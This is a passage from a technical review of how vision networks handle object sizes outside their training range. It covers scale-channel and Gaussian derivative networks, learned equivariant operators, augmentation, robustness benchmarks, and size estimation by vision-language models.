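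The model received the first three frames and had to continue the video. When the video showed a single ball moving at constant speed, the model only had to keep the ball moving. With three million training videos, the average error in speed was 0.012 on values seen in training, close to the measurement error of 0.010, but 0.427 on unseen values. A hundred times more data did not steadily improve results on unseen values. For a mid-sized model, the error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

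Narrow gaps inside the training range caused less trouble. When the model was trained only on very slow and very fast balls, it shifted a medium-speed ball towards one of the two trained ranges. With a smaller gap, it mostly kept the right speed. In collisions between two balls, errors were small for speed pairs missing from training but surrounded by training examples, and large for pairs outside the trained region.

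Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example. The clearest evidence comes from a model trained only on fast balls. When the opening frames showed a slow ball, the model sped it up. After the researchers added mirrored videos to the training data, in which fast balls moved the other way, the model made some slow balls suddenly reverse direction.

Size could change in the same way. In one test, every small training ball was red and every large one blue. When the opening frames showed a combination missing from training, such as a large red ball, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 test videos. Both sizes had appeared in training, so this was a failure of composition. The size changes were slight in a version with a continuous range of sizes, and disappeared when training used only red balls.

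Training on more varied combinations also helped with videos of several falling objects. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 sets of objects, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so this comparison separates variety from quantity less cleanly than the one with coloured shapes. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current video generators capture patterns that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws.

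The error of 0.427 is weaker evidence about size than about speed. It covers balls with an unseen size, an unseen speed or both, and the study gives no separate figure for size. It also measures only the ball's speed, so a model could draw an unusually large ball at the correct size in every frame and still get a high error, or shrink the ball to a familiar size and get a low one.

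## Can scale be built into the network?

Networks with scale built into their design recognise objects at sizes far outside their training range. In the clearest test, such networks were trained on handwritten digits of a single size and averaged more than 99% accuracy on digits from that size up to four times as large, while an ordinary network averaged 51%. The designers had supplied the rule relating small and large objects, so the networks did not discover it themselves.

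### Why convolution handles shifts but not enlargement

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, everywhere in the image, so when an object shifts, the filters' responses shift with it. The network doesn't need to learn this from training examples.

Enlarging an object changes what a fixed-size filter covers. A white line one pixel wide fits under a 3 × 3 filter with black background on both sides. In an image three times as large, the line is three pixels wide, and the same filter centered on it covers only white. Other filters may respond to the edges of the wider line, but nothing in the network's design makes later layers treat the two lines alike. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, point out that the fixed filter size and number of layers give an ordinary network a preferred scale.

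Scale equivariance means equivariance to enlargement, and an ordinary network lacks it. If S_t f is the image f enlarged by a factor of t, a scale-equivariant representation Γ satisfies

Γ(S_t f) = M_t Γ(f), for every image f.

Here M_t, the matching change in the representation, depends only on the amount of enlargement.

There are two ways to get this property. One is to run the same network on several rescaled copies of the image, and the other is to apply a family of rescaled filters to the original image. Jansson and Lindeberg show that the two are mathematically equivalent. Let h_s be the filter h stretched by a factor of s, with its weights divided by s² because it now covers s² times the area. Then

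(f ∗ h_s)(x) = (S_{1/s} f ∗ h)(x/s),

where ∗ means convolution. The left side is the stretched filter's response at position x in the original image. The right side is the unstretched filter's response at the matching position in a copy shrunk by a factor of s. A filter three pixels wide on a half-size copy therefore does the work of a filter six pixels wide on the original. The equation is exact for continuous images but only approximate for pixels, since shrinking an image discards detail.

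### Scale channels, step by step

Each channel in a scale-channel network resizes the image by a different factor, then runs the same small network, with the same weights, on the result. Suppose each factor is √2 times the previous one and the small network has learned to recognise hearts 20 pixels tall. The table shows invented scores for "heart" when the image contains a heart 20 pixels tall and when it contains one 40 pixels tall.

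| Channel | Height of 20-pixel heart in channel | Score | Height of 40-pixel heart in channel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 20 | 9 | 40 | 1 |
| Shrunk by √2 | 14 | 5 | 28 | 4 |
| Shrunk by 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 9 |
| Shrunk by 2√2 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| Shrunk by 4 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The small network gives its best score, 9, when the heart in its channel is 20 pixels tall. For the larger heart, this happens in the channel that halves the image. Doubling the object has moved the whole pattern of scores two channels along, because √2 × √2 = 2. In symbols, if s is the factor by which a channel resizes the image, then

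Γ(S_t f)(s) = Γ(f)(st).

The change M_t is therefore a simple move along the list of channels.

The last step, pooling, combines the channels into one score for each class. Max pooling takes the highest score, which is 9 for both hearts, so the class label doesn't depend on size. The size can still be recovered from the position of the highest score. If that position has moved k channels, the heart is 20 × (√2)ᵏ pixels tall, which gives 40 when k = 2.

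Average pooling can go wrong when an object's pattern of scores extends past the first or last channel. The average score is 3.2 for the smaller heart and 4.2 for the larger one, because part of the smaller heart's pattern lies outside the five channels. Suppose two more channels enlarge the image by √2 and 2. The smaller heart then scores 4 and 1 in them, and if the larger heart scores 0 in both, both averages are 3. For this reason, Jansson and Lindeberg recommend including a few channels beyond the sizes of interest. They also recommend training the network from scratch with all its channels, so that it learns to give low scores to objects that appear much too large or too small.

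### Digits up to eight times the training size

Jansson and Lindeberg created MNIST Large Scale by resizing handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset to between half and eight times their original size and placing them on a canvas 112 pixels wide. At four times the original size, the image fills the canvas, and at the largest sizes parts of the digit are cut off.

Each network trained on 50,000 digits of a single size, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The scale-channel networks had about 70,000 weights and the ordinary convolutional network about 90,000. The ordinary network had more layers so that its later filters could cover a whole large digit. The first five rows of the table show the accuracy of networks trained only at size 1, and the last row shows that of an ordinary network trained on sizes 1 to 4.

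| Network | Sizes ½ to 1 | Sizes 1 to 4 | Sizes 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.3% | 50.8% | 11.9% |
| Scale channels, learned combination | 80.8% | 48.6% | 4.6% |
| Scale channels, sliding window | 95.1% | 97.6% | 69.5% |
| Scale channels, average pooling | 99.2% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| Scale channels, max pooling | 99.2% | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary network, trained on sizes 1 to 4 | 88.2% | 99.1% | 74.0% |

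With ten digits, guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the ordinary network could barely recognise the largest digits. Its 50.8% for sizes 1 to 4 overstates how well it handled new sizes, because this range includes the training size. Accuracy fell sharply once the size differed from the training size by more than a factor of √2. The ordinary network in the last row learned to recognise digits across a fourfold range of sizes, but still did not recognise larger ones reliably. Max pooling did better on these larger digits after training at only one size.

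The networks with max or average pooling also extrapolated from large sizes to small ones. After training at size 4, the network with max pooling was 99.0% accurate on sizes ½ to 1, compared with 11.5% for the ordinary network.

The second row shows that scale channels alone aren't enough. This network passed all its channels' outputs to a final layer with learned weights instead of pooling them. When every training digit has the same size, some channels contribute almost nothing useful, and their weights in the final layer can take nearly any value without increasing the training error. Those channels first matter when the network is given a large digit. The untrained pixel weights in the example of centred discs were underdetermined in the same way. Adding more channels made the network worse at new sizes. It could have learned equal weights for all channels, which would amount to average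 pooling, but training at one size didn't favour that solution.

The sliding-window network failed for a different reason. It searched the whole of each resized image, so the channels that enlarged the image most processed many partial views of a digit. A curve from a large 8 might resemble a complete 0, for example, and that fragment could produce the highest score. The two best networks avoid this by processing a window with the same number of pixels in every channel. The window covers only the centre in fine detail when a channel enlarges the image, and a wider area more coarsely when a channel shrinks it. Jansson and Lindeberg call this foveated processing, after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision.

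### Filters with an adjustable width

Gaussian derivative networks take the second route and rescale the filters. Their basic ingredient is the Gaussian, a smooth bell-shaped bump whose width σ the designer can set to any value. Its first derivatives respond to edges, and its second derivatives respond to lines and blobs. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, describe a layer as a weighted sum of these responses:

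C₀ + σ(C_x L_x + C_y L_y) + ½σ²(C_xx L_xx + 2C_xy L_xy + C_yy L_yy).

L is the image after blurring with a Gaussian of width σ, and the subscripts mark its derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Training sets only the weights C. The factors σ and σ² compensate for the gentler slopes of a more blurred image. If the object's size and σ both double, the layer gives the same output at the matching point. A network can therefore use one set of weights in several scale channels, each with a different σ, and pool their outputs as before.

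The 2024 networks had few layers, which limited their accuracy on photographs. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026) added skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train. They also preserve scale equivariance, because enlarging the image enlarges both parts of the sum by the same factor. The new networks have 18 layers and six channels, and σ differs by a factor of √2 between adjacent channels.

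The tests use versions of three image collections in which the training images keep their original size. The test images range from half to twice that size, a fourfold range. The results are averages over five runs:

- **Fashion-MNIST** (grey pictures of clothes): accuracy was 94.3% at the training size and almost the same at most other sizes, with a small drop for the smallest images.
- **CIFAR-10** (small photographs of animals and vehicles): accuracy was 92.2% to 92.5% at the training size, depending on the pooling method. This was about 7 percentage points better than the 2024 networks. The gain reached about 12 points on enlarged images and 8.5 points on reduced ones.
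- **STL-10** (larger photographs of similar subjects): accuracy was 88.2% to 89.5% at the training size. With two of the three pooling methods it did not fall at all up to twice that size. At half size it was lower by up to 9 to 11.5 points, or roughly 77% to 80%.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg also trained single-channel versions. These had the same kind of filters, but their accuracy dropped sharply on all three datasets when object size changed. The smooth filters alone therefore don't explain the success at new sizes.

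A test on traffic signs and aerial photographs is closer to the problem of an engineer who has only small objects to train on. The networks trained on objects 17 to 32 pixels long and then had to recognise objects up to 64 pixels long. In other runs, they trained on medium or large objects. Each class had only 25 training examples, which appeared at every size within the training range. In all these runs, the new networks' accuracy varied less with object size than that of the 2024 networks and that of three of the strongest networks other researchers had tested on the same images.

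DISCO, one of those three, also has scale-equivariant layers, so such layers do not guarantee good results at new sizes. On CIFAR-10, a version of DISCO with about five times as many weights as the new network was nearly 4 points more accurate at the training size, but it fell behind once the size differed by about a factor of √2. Its filters covered a narrower range of scales, but widening that range did not help much. Perzanowski and Lindeberg ran this comparison themselves, and tuning can change the results a lot. Changes to a smaller version of DISCO raised its accuracy on small images by as much as 10 points but lowered it by a similar amount on large ones.

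### Can these networks report the size?

The accuracy figures measure only whether a network names the object correctly. The dSprites test of Schott and colleagues also requires the network to give the object's size, which pooling removes from the final output. To recover the size, an engineer has to check which channel responded most strongly.

There is evidence that the winning channel's scale increases with the size of the object. When Jansson and Lindeberg recorded which channels contributed most to each decision, the selected scale grew in proportion to the size of the digit in both networks with foveated pooling. Perzanowski and Lindeberg found a similar trend on photographs. They also pasted several pieces of clothing into one image and drew a circle around each detected object, with a radius set by the winning channel. When they doubled the size of the clothes, the circles roughly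 doubled in size too. They showed this on example images and did not measure the error in the estimated sizes.

In photographs, the winning channel may measure a part of the object instead of the whole. The STL-10 networks use the strongest response anywhere in the image, which often comes from an animal's face or a car's wheels. When the object doubles in size, the estimate also doubles if the network still responds to the same part, but it changes by the wrong amount if the network switches from the face to the whole body. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfident answers, generally improved accuracy at new sizes but spread the response over more channels, so the best settings for classifying objects may not be the best for estimating their size.

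Channels a factor of √2 apart are also too coarse to detect small differences in size. The whole range of dSprites sizes covers only two such steps, and the two held-out sizes lie about one third and two thirds of a step beyond the largest training size. Distinguishing them would require more closely spaced channels or a way to estimate where the peak lies between two channels.

Training an ordinary readout to predict size from all the channels would be risky, because large objects would again activate channels that had contributed little during training, as in the network with a learned final layer. A fixed formula, such as 20 × (√2)ᵏ in the heart example, avoids this problem because it applies to every channel.

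### Where the built-in rule stops working

Scale invariance is exact only with infinitely many channels, and a real network works only over the range that its channels cover. Jansson and Lindeberg trained networks at size 2 and varied this range. Each time they widened it, the pooled networks became accurate over a wider range of sizes, without any new training images. The spacing between channels mattered less. Channels a factor of √2 apart were clearly better than channels a factor of 2 apart, but halving the steps again added very little.

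The number of channels grows slowly with the range. At a spacing of √2, a sixteenfold range takes 9 channels and a hundredfold range takes 15. Image resolution becomes a problem sooner, since an object 20 pixels tall would be 2,000 pixels tall when enlarged a hundredfold. A car also shows different details at 2,000 pixels long than at 20, so the large image isn't just a magnified copy of the small one. Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that one kind of processing can handle a hundredfold range, and expect very small and very large objects to need different strategies.

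Missing pixels limit the results even over a fourfold range of sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg tested their networks on resized CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide. At half size, accuracy was above 70%, compared with about 40% for an ordinary network. At double size, it was about 50%, compared with about 30%. Shrinking these pictures removes details that no channel can restore, and enlarging them on the same canvas cuts off their edges. The later version of CIFAR-10 has a canvas 64 pixels wide, so a doubled picture fits. This easier test partly explains the newer networks' better results. At smaller sizes, the rest of the canvas is filled with mirror images of the photograph's edges, which may introduce misleading shapes.

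The object's position also matters, because every channel in the digit networks resizes the image around its centre. An object near the edge therefore moves outward as it grows and may leave the window. The STL-10 networks can find an object elsewhere in the image, but they give only one label for the whole picture. Perzanowski and Lindeberg outline an extension that keeps several peaks, each with its own position and scale. They tried it on the pasted clothes and on three photographs, including one of a cat in front of a car. It found the right objects, along with some weaker wrong ones, but it is not yet a tested object detector.

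Running the same network in several channels also takes more computing time and memory. For STL-10, Perzanowski and Lindeberg could fit only 17 images at a time in the memory of one graphics processor. Training a single channel first and then copying its weights to the others reduced these demands and often improved accuracy on small objects. A more compact type of convolution cut the number of weights by about two thirds with similar accuracy on STL-10, but these networks were harder to train.

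### Has the network learned to extrapolate?

Judged by its inputs and outputs, a scale-channel network extrapolates, since it gives correct answers for sizes that never occurred in training. But it does so by rescaling the image to a familiar size. In the heart example, the half-size channel shrinks a 40-pixel heart to 20 pixels, the size the small network has already learned to recognize. The network learned what a heart looks like, but the designer built in the assumption that enlarging a heart doesn't change its class, and chose which sizes the channels cover.

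The network with a learned final layer is good evidence that training on one size doesn't teach this rule. It had the same kind of channels and could have represented the right combination, but did no better than an ordinary network. These results agree with Rocha and colleagues' view that networks need the right structure to extrapolate, but don't show that a person must always build it in.

A built-in rule can also be wrong for the task. If a network has to tell a capital O from a small o of the same shape, pooling over scales removes the difference between them. A built-in rule also covers only one kind of change. The rotation-equivariant networks in Schott and colleagues' benchmark still had trouble with out-of-range factors, and scale channels would not help a network recognise an object at a new angle.

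### Learning the transformation from examples

Some researchers try to have the network learn the rule for a transformation. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a network to represent one small step of a transformation as a matrix φ applied to the representation. If φ is right for one step, applying it repeatedly should reproduce many steps, including more than occurred in training.

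The test used blue MNIST digits on a random black-and-white chequered background. The digits either turned in steps of 36 degrees or shifted in steps of 2 pixels. A digit that left one side of the image came back on the opposite side. Training covered turns of up to 72 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels in either direction.

In each training example, the network received two versions of the same digit, x₁ and x₂, together with the numbers of steps, k₁ and k₂, that had produced them. An encoder E turned each version into 70 numbers, and the matrix then undid the steps:

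Z₁ = φ^(−k₁) E(x₁), Z₂ = φ^(−k₂) E(x₂).

Training pushed Z₁ and Z₂ to be equal and taught a classifier to identify the digit from Z₁. It also pushed φ⁷⁰ towards the identity matrix, so that 70 steps would return a digit to its starting point.

At test time the network was not given how far the digit had turned or moved. It tried undoing each possible number of steps and chose the number whose result was closest to a set of stored examples. The table compares this method with a network that had the same encoder and classifier but no matrix. Each cell gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the turns or shifts it covers.

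| Change | No matrix, trained values | No matrix, unseen values | Learned matrix, trained values | Learned matrix, unseen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 74–79% | 25–32% | 85–89% | 86–87% |
| Vertical shift | 78–83% | 14–51% | 92–94% | 91–93% |
| Horizontal shift | 88–89% | 28–80% | 92–94% | 72–93% |

For rotation and vertical shifts, accuracy was almost as high outside the training range as inside it. For horizontal shifts, it fell to 72% at the largest shift. Some errors came from choosing the wrong number of steps. But even when Dinh and Deny gave the network the correct number, accuracy at the largest horizontal shifts was only about 84%, compared with about 96% in the training range. The learned step therefore became less accurate when repeated many times. Given the correct number of steps, a matrix that Dinh and Deny designed by hand was still 92% accurate at the largest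 shift.

The method also handled new combinations of shifts. After training only on separate horizontal and vertical shifts, the network recognised most digits that had moved in both directions, provided the two shifts were known.

This method needs less prior knowledge than scale channels, but the designer still has to tell the network how many steps separate the training images and that the steps eventually return to the start. Dinh and Deny describe the second assumption as weak because the number of steps they assume, 70, is much larger than the true number. But the digits return to the start after 10 turns or 14 shifts, and 70 is a multiple of both, so the assumption is true in both cases. The experiments don't show what would happen with a number that wasn't a multiple of the true one.

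Dinh and Deny did not test changes in size, and their method would need changes to handle them. No number of enlargements brings an object back to its original size, so the assumption about φ⁷⁰ would be false. Undoing a step is also harder, because shrinking an object removes detail and enlarging it can push parts out of the picture, whereas a shift that wraps around the image keeps every pixel. Even for rotations and shifts, Dinh and Deny say there is not yet a theory of how reliably a learned step will work beyond the training range, and nobody has shown that such methods work out of distribution on large, complex image collections.

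## Does more varied training data remove the problem?

More varied training data can fix a network's errors on large objects if the new images contain large objects. The network may still fail on objects larger than any in the new images, so the improvement doesn't show that it has learned a rule for size.

"More data" can mean three things. Suppose an engineer has trained a network to measure discs with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, and it fails at a radius of 27. The engineer could add more discs with the same radii, add discs with radii from 21 to 30, or start from a network pretrained on millions of other pictures, some of which probably contained large round objects.

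More discs with the same radii are unlikely to help, as Sethi and colleagues found with image generators.

Adding larger discs helps, but a radius of 27 is then inside the training range, so a test at 27 no longer measures extrapolation. A network like model B, whose answers never exceed the largest training size, would be correct up to 30 and wrong from 31. The engineer would have to test radii above 30 to find out whether the network learned a rule from the wider range. That test may be unnecessary if no disc in the application has a radius above 30.

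### Rescaling images and their labels

Random rescaling is an easy way to widen the range of object sizes in the training data. During training, a program enlarges or shrinks each image by a random factor. If the label is the object's class, it stays the same, since an enlarged heart is still a heart. But the network learns to handle only the sizes that the program produces. Jansson and Lindeberg trained an ordinary network on a fourfold range of digit sizes, and it was still unreliable on digits larger than those.

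If the label is the size, the program has to change it too. For a radius in pixels this is easy, since enlarging a disc of radius 20 by a factor of 1.5 gives a disc of radius 30. The dSprites size codes are harder because they start at 0 and the smallest object has a scale of 0.5. Enlarging an object with code k by a factor of s gives the code

k′ = s(k + 5) − 5.

For example, enlarging an object with size code 3 by a quarter gives a new code of 1.25 × 8 − 5 = 5. Multiplying the code by 1.25 would wrongly give 3.75. If the program enlarges the whole image, an object away from the centre also moves outwards, so its position labels must change.

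Whoever writes a program that enlarges objects to make new training examples needs to know how enlargement changes the label, which is the rule the network was supposed to learn. The program applies that rule, so the network trains on large objects and still doesn't have to extrapolate.

Enlarging a photograph enlarges the background along with the object, so the object's size relative to its surroundings stays the same. If the label is the object's real size in centimetres, it should not change either, because the object itself is no bigger.

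### Seven million images of controlled objects

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, ran the main earlier test of variation on realistic objects. They placed 2,700 computer models of objects, 50 from each of 54 classes, in front of photographs of skies, water, cities, homes and grass. They varied each object's pose, position, size, lighting colour and background, first separately, then in pairs and then all together, which produced about 7 million images.

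The study tested eleven pretrained networks, including CLIP, ResNet-50 and several vision transformers. The researchers chose one usual value for each factor and trained the networks to name objects shown at those values. They then tested the networks on new objects, varying one factor at a time. In linear evaluation they trained only a new last layer, and in fine-tuning they trained all the weights. The table shows average accuracy at the usual values and how many percentage points it fell when one factor varied.

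| | Linear evaluation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the usual values | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Fall when pose varied | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Fall when background varied | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Fall when size varied | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Fall when position varied | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Fall when lighting colour varied | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that networks handle position and lighting colour well because common augmentations imitate those changes. Shifting a whole image is much like moving the object, and shifting its colours is much like changing the lighting. Changing an object's size against a fixed background is harder to imitate by altering pixels, because the object has to change while its surroundings stay the same.

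Pretraining on more images had a mixed effect on the drop for size. Four kinds of network each came in two versions, one pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and the other on 14 million. After fine-tuning, the drop averaged 21.2 points with 1.2 million images and 17.9 with 14 million, but one of the four networks did slightly worse with more images. With linear evaluation, two of the four did worse with more images.

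The researchers also tested CLIP without further training, by comparing each image with short descriptions such as "a photo of a chair". A version trained on 400 million images scored 30.1% at the usual size and 18.4% when size varied. A version trained on 2 billion images scored 31.9% and 18.2%, so five times as many images did not improve accuracy when size varied.

These figures are limited evidence about large objects. The networks had to name the objects, not report their size. The study averages over all the test sizes, so it doesn't show whether the networks did worse on objects that were too large or on ones that were too small.

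### Does variation carry over to other objects and classes?

In another experiment, some training objects appeared at many sizes and the rest only at the usual size. All the test objects were new. The next table averages the scores that Ibrahim and colleagues report for the eleven fine-tuned networks.

| Training objects shown at many sizes | Accuracy at the usual size | Accuracy at varied sizes |
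|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 43.5% |
| 25% | 84.0% | 64.2% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 70.2% |
| 95% | 75.5% | 75.9% |

Varying the size of only 5% of the objects was worse than varying none. Ibrahim and colleagues say the networks overfit to the few objects that varied. Results at new sizes improved once at least a quarter of the objects varied.

When 95% of objects varied, the gap between the two columns disappeared, but partly because accuracy at the usual size was lower than in the 5% condition for all eleven networks. Most of the usual-size scores are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that the test had only 54 images at that size, so small differences in that column mean little.

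Variation carried over even less well between classes. The researchers chose 27 of the 54 classes at random and varied the size of half the objects in each. The other 27 appeared only at the usual size. The average gap for size between the two groups was 48 points, more than twice the fall when no training object had varied. Only classes very similar in meaning to a varied class did noticeably better.

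A correlation in the training data may explain this. Every object of unusual size belonged to one of the 27 varied classes, so a network could learn that an unusually large object was never from the other 27. If chairs varied in size and lamps did not, the network would then treat a lamp's large size as evidence that it was a chair. Every size occurred in training, so this is a failure of composition. An engineer therefore can't count on adding large chairs to the training data to improve recognition of large lamps.

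### Newer image encoders and shrinking objects

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested 18 versions of CLIP and the related SigLIP models on objects that took up less of the image. They took photographs from 33 ImageNet classes and gave the objects new backgrounds with an image editor. To shrink an object, they placed the picture on a canvas up to eight times as large and had an image generator fill in the rest. The models then chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

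Every model's accuracy fell by between 25 and 32 percentage points. The most accurate model fell from 65.2% to 39.3%. Moving the object to a different part of the image made little difference, as in the earlier study.

Models failed on smaller objects partly because they relied on the background. For one large CLIP model, the share of errors in which it relied mainly on the background rose from 16% to 30% when the objects shrank. For example, a model recognised an elephant beside a railway track but called a smaller version of the same elephant a freight car. Smaller objects also cover fewer pixels, but using higher-resolution images didn't solve the problem. One SigLIP model scored 37.8% on shrunken objects with images 384 pixels wide and 36.4% with images 512 pixels wide.

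*QLIP* (2025) gives a possible reason for such results. CLIP's encoder trains on images of one fixed size, which biases it towards medium-sized features. Ordinary convolutional networks have a similar bias. If this is the cause, very large objects should also be difficult, but Agarwal and colleagues tested only smaller ones.

There is less evidence on object size for the DINO family, which learns from images without captions. DINOv2 did best on size in the tests by Uselis and colleagues, but the readout had been trained on all the sizes tested. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on computer-generated objects with controlled sizes and colours. Models trained on an infant's visual experience, including a DINO model, were better at telling sizes apart than models trained on web images, but much worse with colours. A larger and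 more varied training set therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at distinguishing every factor.

### Vision-language models

Testers can ask a vision-language model about size directly because it answers written questions about images. The controlled tests mostly measure whether models do worse on small objects. In *CIVET* (2025), models answered questions about the properties and positions of computer-generated objects and objects cut from photographs. Shrinking the objects to a quarter of their regular size lowered accuracy in most cases.

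In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models with 3 to 397 billion parameters for the real dimensions of everyday objects. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true length. On photographs of cluttered scenes, the best models scored 30.8% and a person scored 39.3%. ChatGPT 5.5 scored 36.9% without receiving the images, using only its knowledge of how large such objects usually are, so a correct answer about size may not involve any measurement.

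The researchers also removed the background and resized the object to 1.4 times and 0.6 times its original size. If a model's estimate were proportional to the object's width in the image, its estimate for the larger version would be 2.33 times its estimate for the smaller one, and if it ignored the width, the two would be equal. The estimates changed, but in no consistent direction. Training some of the models further on a large set of measured objects improved their estimates, but Meivar and colleagues found that the models still did not learn to use perspective and the layout of the scene.

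Further training can even strengthen a wrong rule about size. Objects that look larger in photographs are often closer to the camera, so a model can use size to guess distance. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested this with two objects in a computer-generated tunnel, enlarging the farther object while shrinking the nearer one. Models that relied on size became less accurate as the farther object grew. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of two model families, Molmo and NVILA, but often made them rely more on size.

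Online services add another difficulty, because they may resize an image before the model receives it. Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out the resizing rules for seven current models in *Know When to Zoom*. Newer Claude models receive a photo of 4000 × 3000 pixels at about 2212 × 1659, and they receive a photo of 8000 × 6000 pixels, which has the same shape, at that same size. If a tester placed an object 40 pixels wide in the smaller photo and one 80 pixels wide in the larger, the model would receive an object about 22 pixels wide both times, so the test would not compare two object sizes.

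Vohra and Xu measured the effect by printing short codes on plain backgrounds. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 to read the letters half the time, they had to be 4.2 pixels high on a canvas 1,024 pixels wide and 12 pixels high on one 8,000 pixels wide. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small details in real photos. Cutting each photo into up to nine tiles and sending them with an overview raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 14.5 points.

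Resizing by the service does not explain the whole gain. On the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Sonnet 5.5. Vohra and Xu think tiles help because the object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo. Like a scale channel, a tile brings the object closer to a size that the model handles well. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) adds that enlarging an image can help when the limit is how the model divides it into patches, but not when the pixels don't show the detail.

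### Why unknown training data make these tests hard to read

These results from pretrained models don't clearly test extrapolation, because nobody knows which object sizes were in the training data. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) lists the training collections of several encoders: 142 million images for DINOv2, about 1.7 billion for DINOv3, and the LAION-2B collection for OpenCLIP. If DINOv3 handled a very large chair correctly, it might have learned a rule for size or trained on thousands of close-ups of chairs.

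Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model that fails to recognize a small elephant has probably trained on small elephants, since distant animals are common in photographs. It may fail because detail is lost, because of the background, or because that size was rare in training.

A complete record of the training photographs would not show which object sizes the encoder saw, because the training program crops and resizes the photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) describes training on large crops 256 pixels wide and small crops 112 pixels wide. A chair that takes up a tenth of a photograph can fill a crop. An experimenter would also need a record of the crops, or would need to train a new encoder on images with the large objects removed.

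As a partial solution, an experimenter can freeze a pretrained encoder, train one readout on small and medium objects and another on all sizes, and test both on large objects. If only the second succeeds, the encoder preserves the size of large objects but the first readout fails to extrapolate. If both succeed, the features let a readout extrapolate, but this may be because the encoder's pretraining data included large objects. Ding's camera experiment has the same limitation.

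### Does web-scale data make the question irrelevant?

A model trained on billions of photographs probably never has to extrapolate in an object's size in the image. An object that fits in the picture can't be larger than the frame, and random rescaling can produce any size up to that limit. None of the studies above documents a web-trained model that failed because an object was larger in the image than any in its training data.

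But a dataset can include every size without including every object at every size. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. Most possible pairs never occurred, and "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are among their examples of rare or missing pairs. The images may cover more combinations than the captions do, because a caption may not mention that a seat is tiny. Still, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any dataset, and a missing pair of object and size is a problem of composition.

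When Ibrahim and colleagues varied all the factors together in the 7-million-image dataset, they used 11 values each for position, pose, size and lighting colour, and 10 backgrounds. That makes 11⁴ × 10 = 146,410 combinations for each object, or about 395 million images for all 2,700 objects. They rendered 1,000 combinations per object, less than 1% of the total, even though they could have rendered any combination they wanted.
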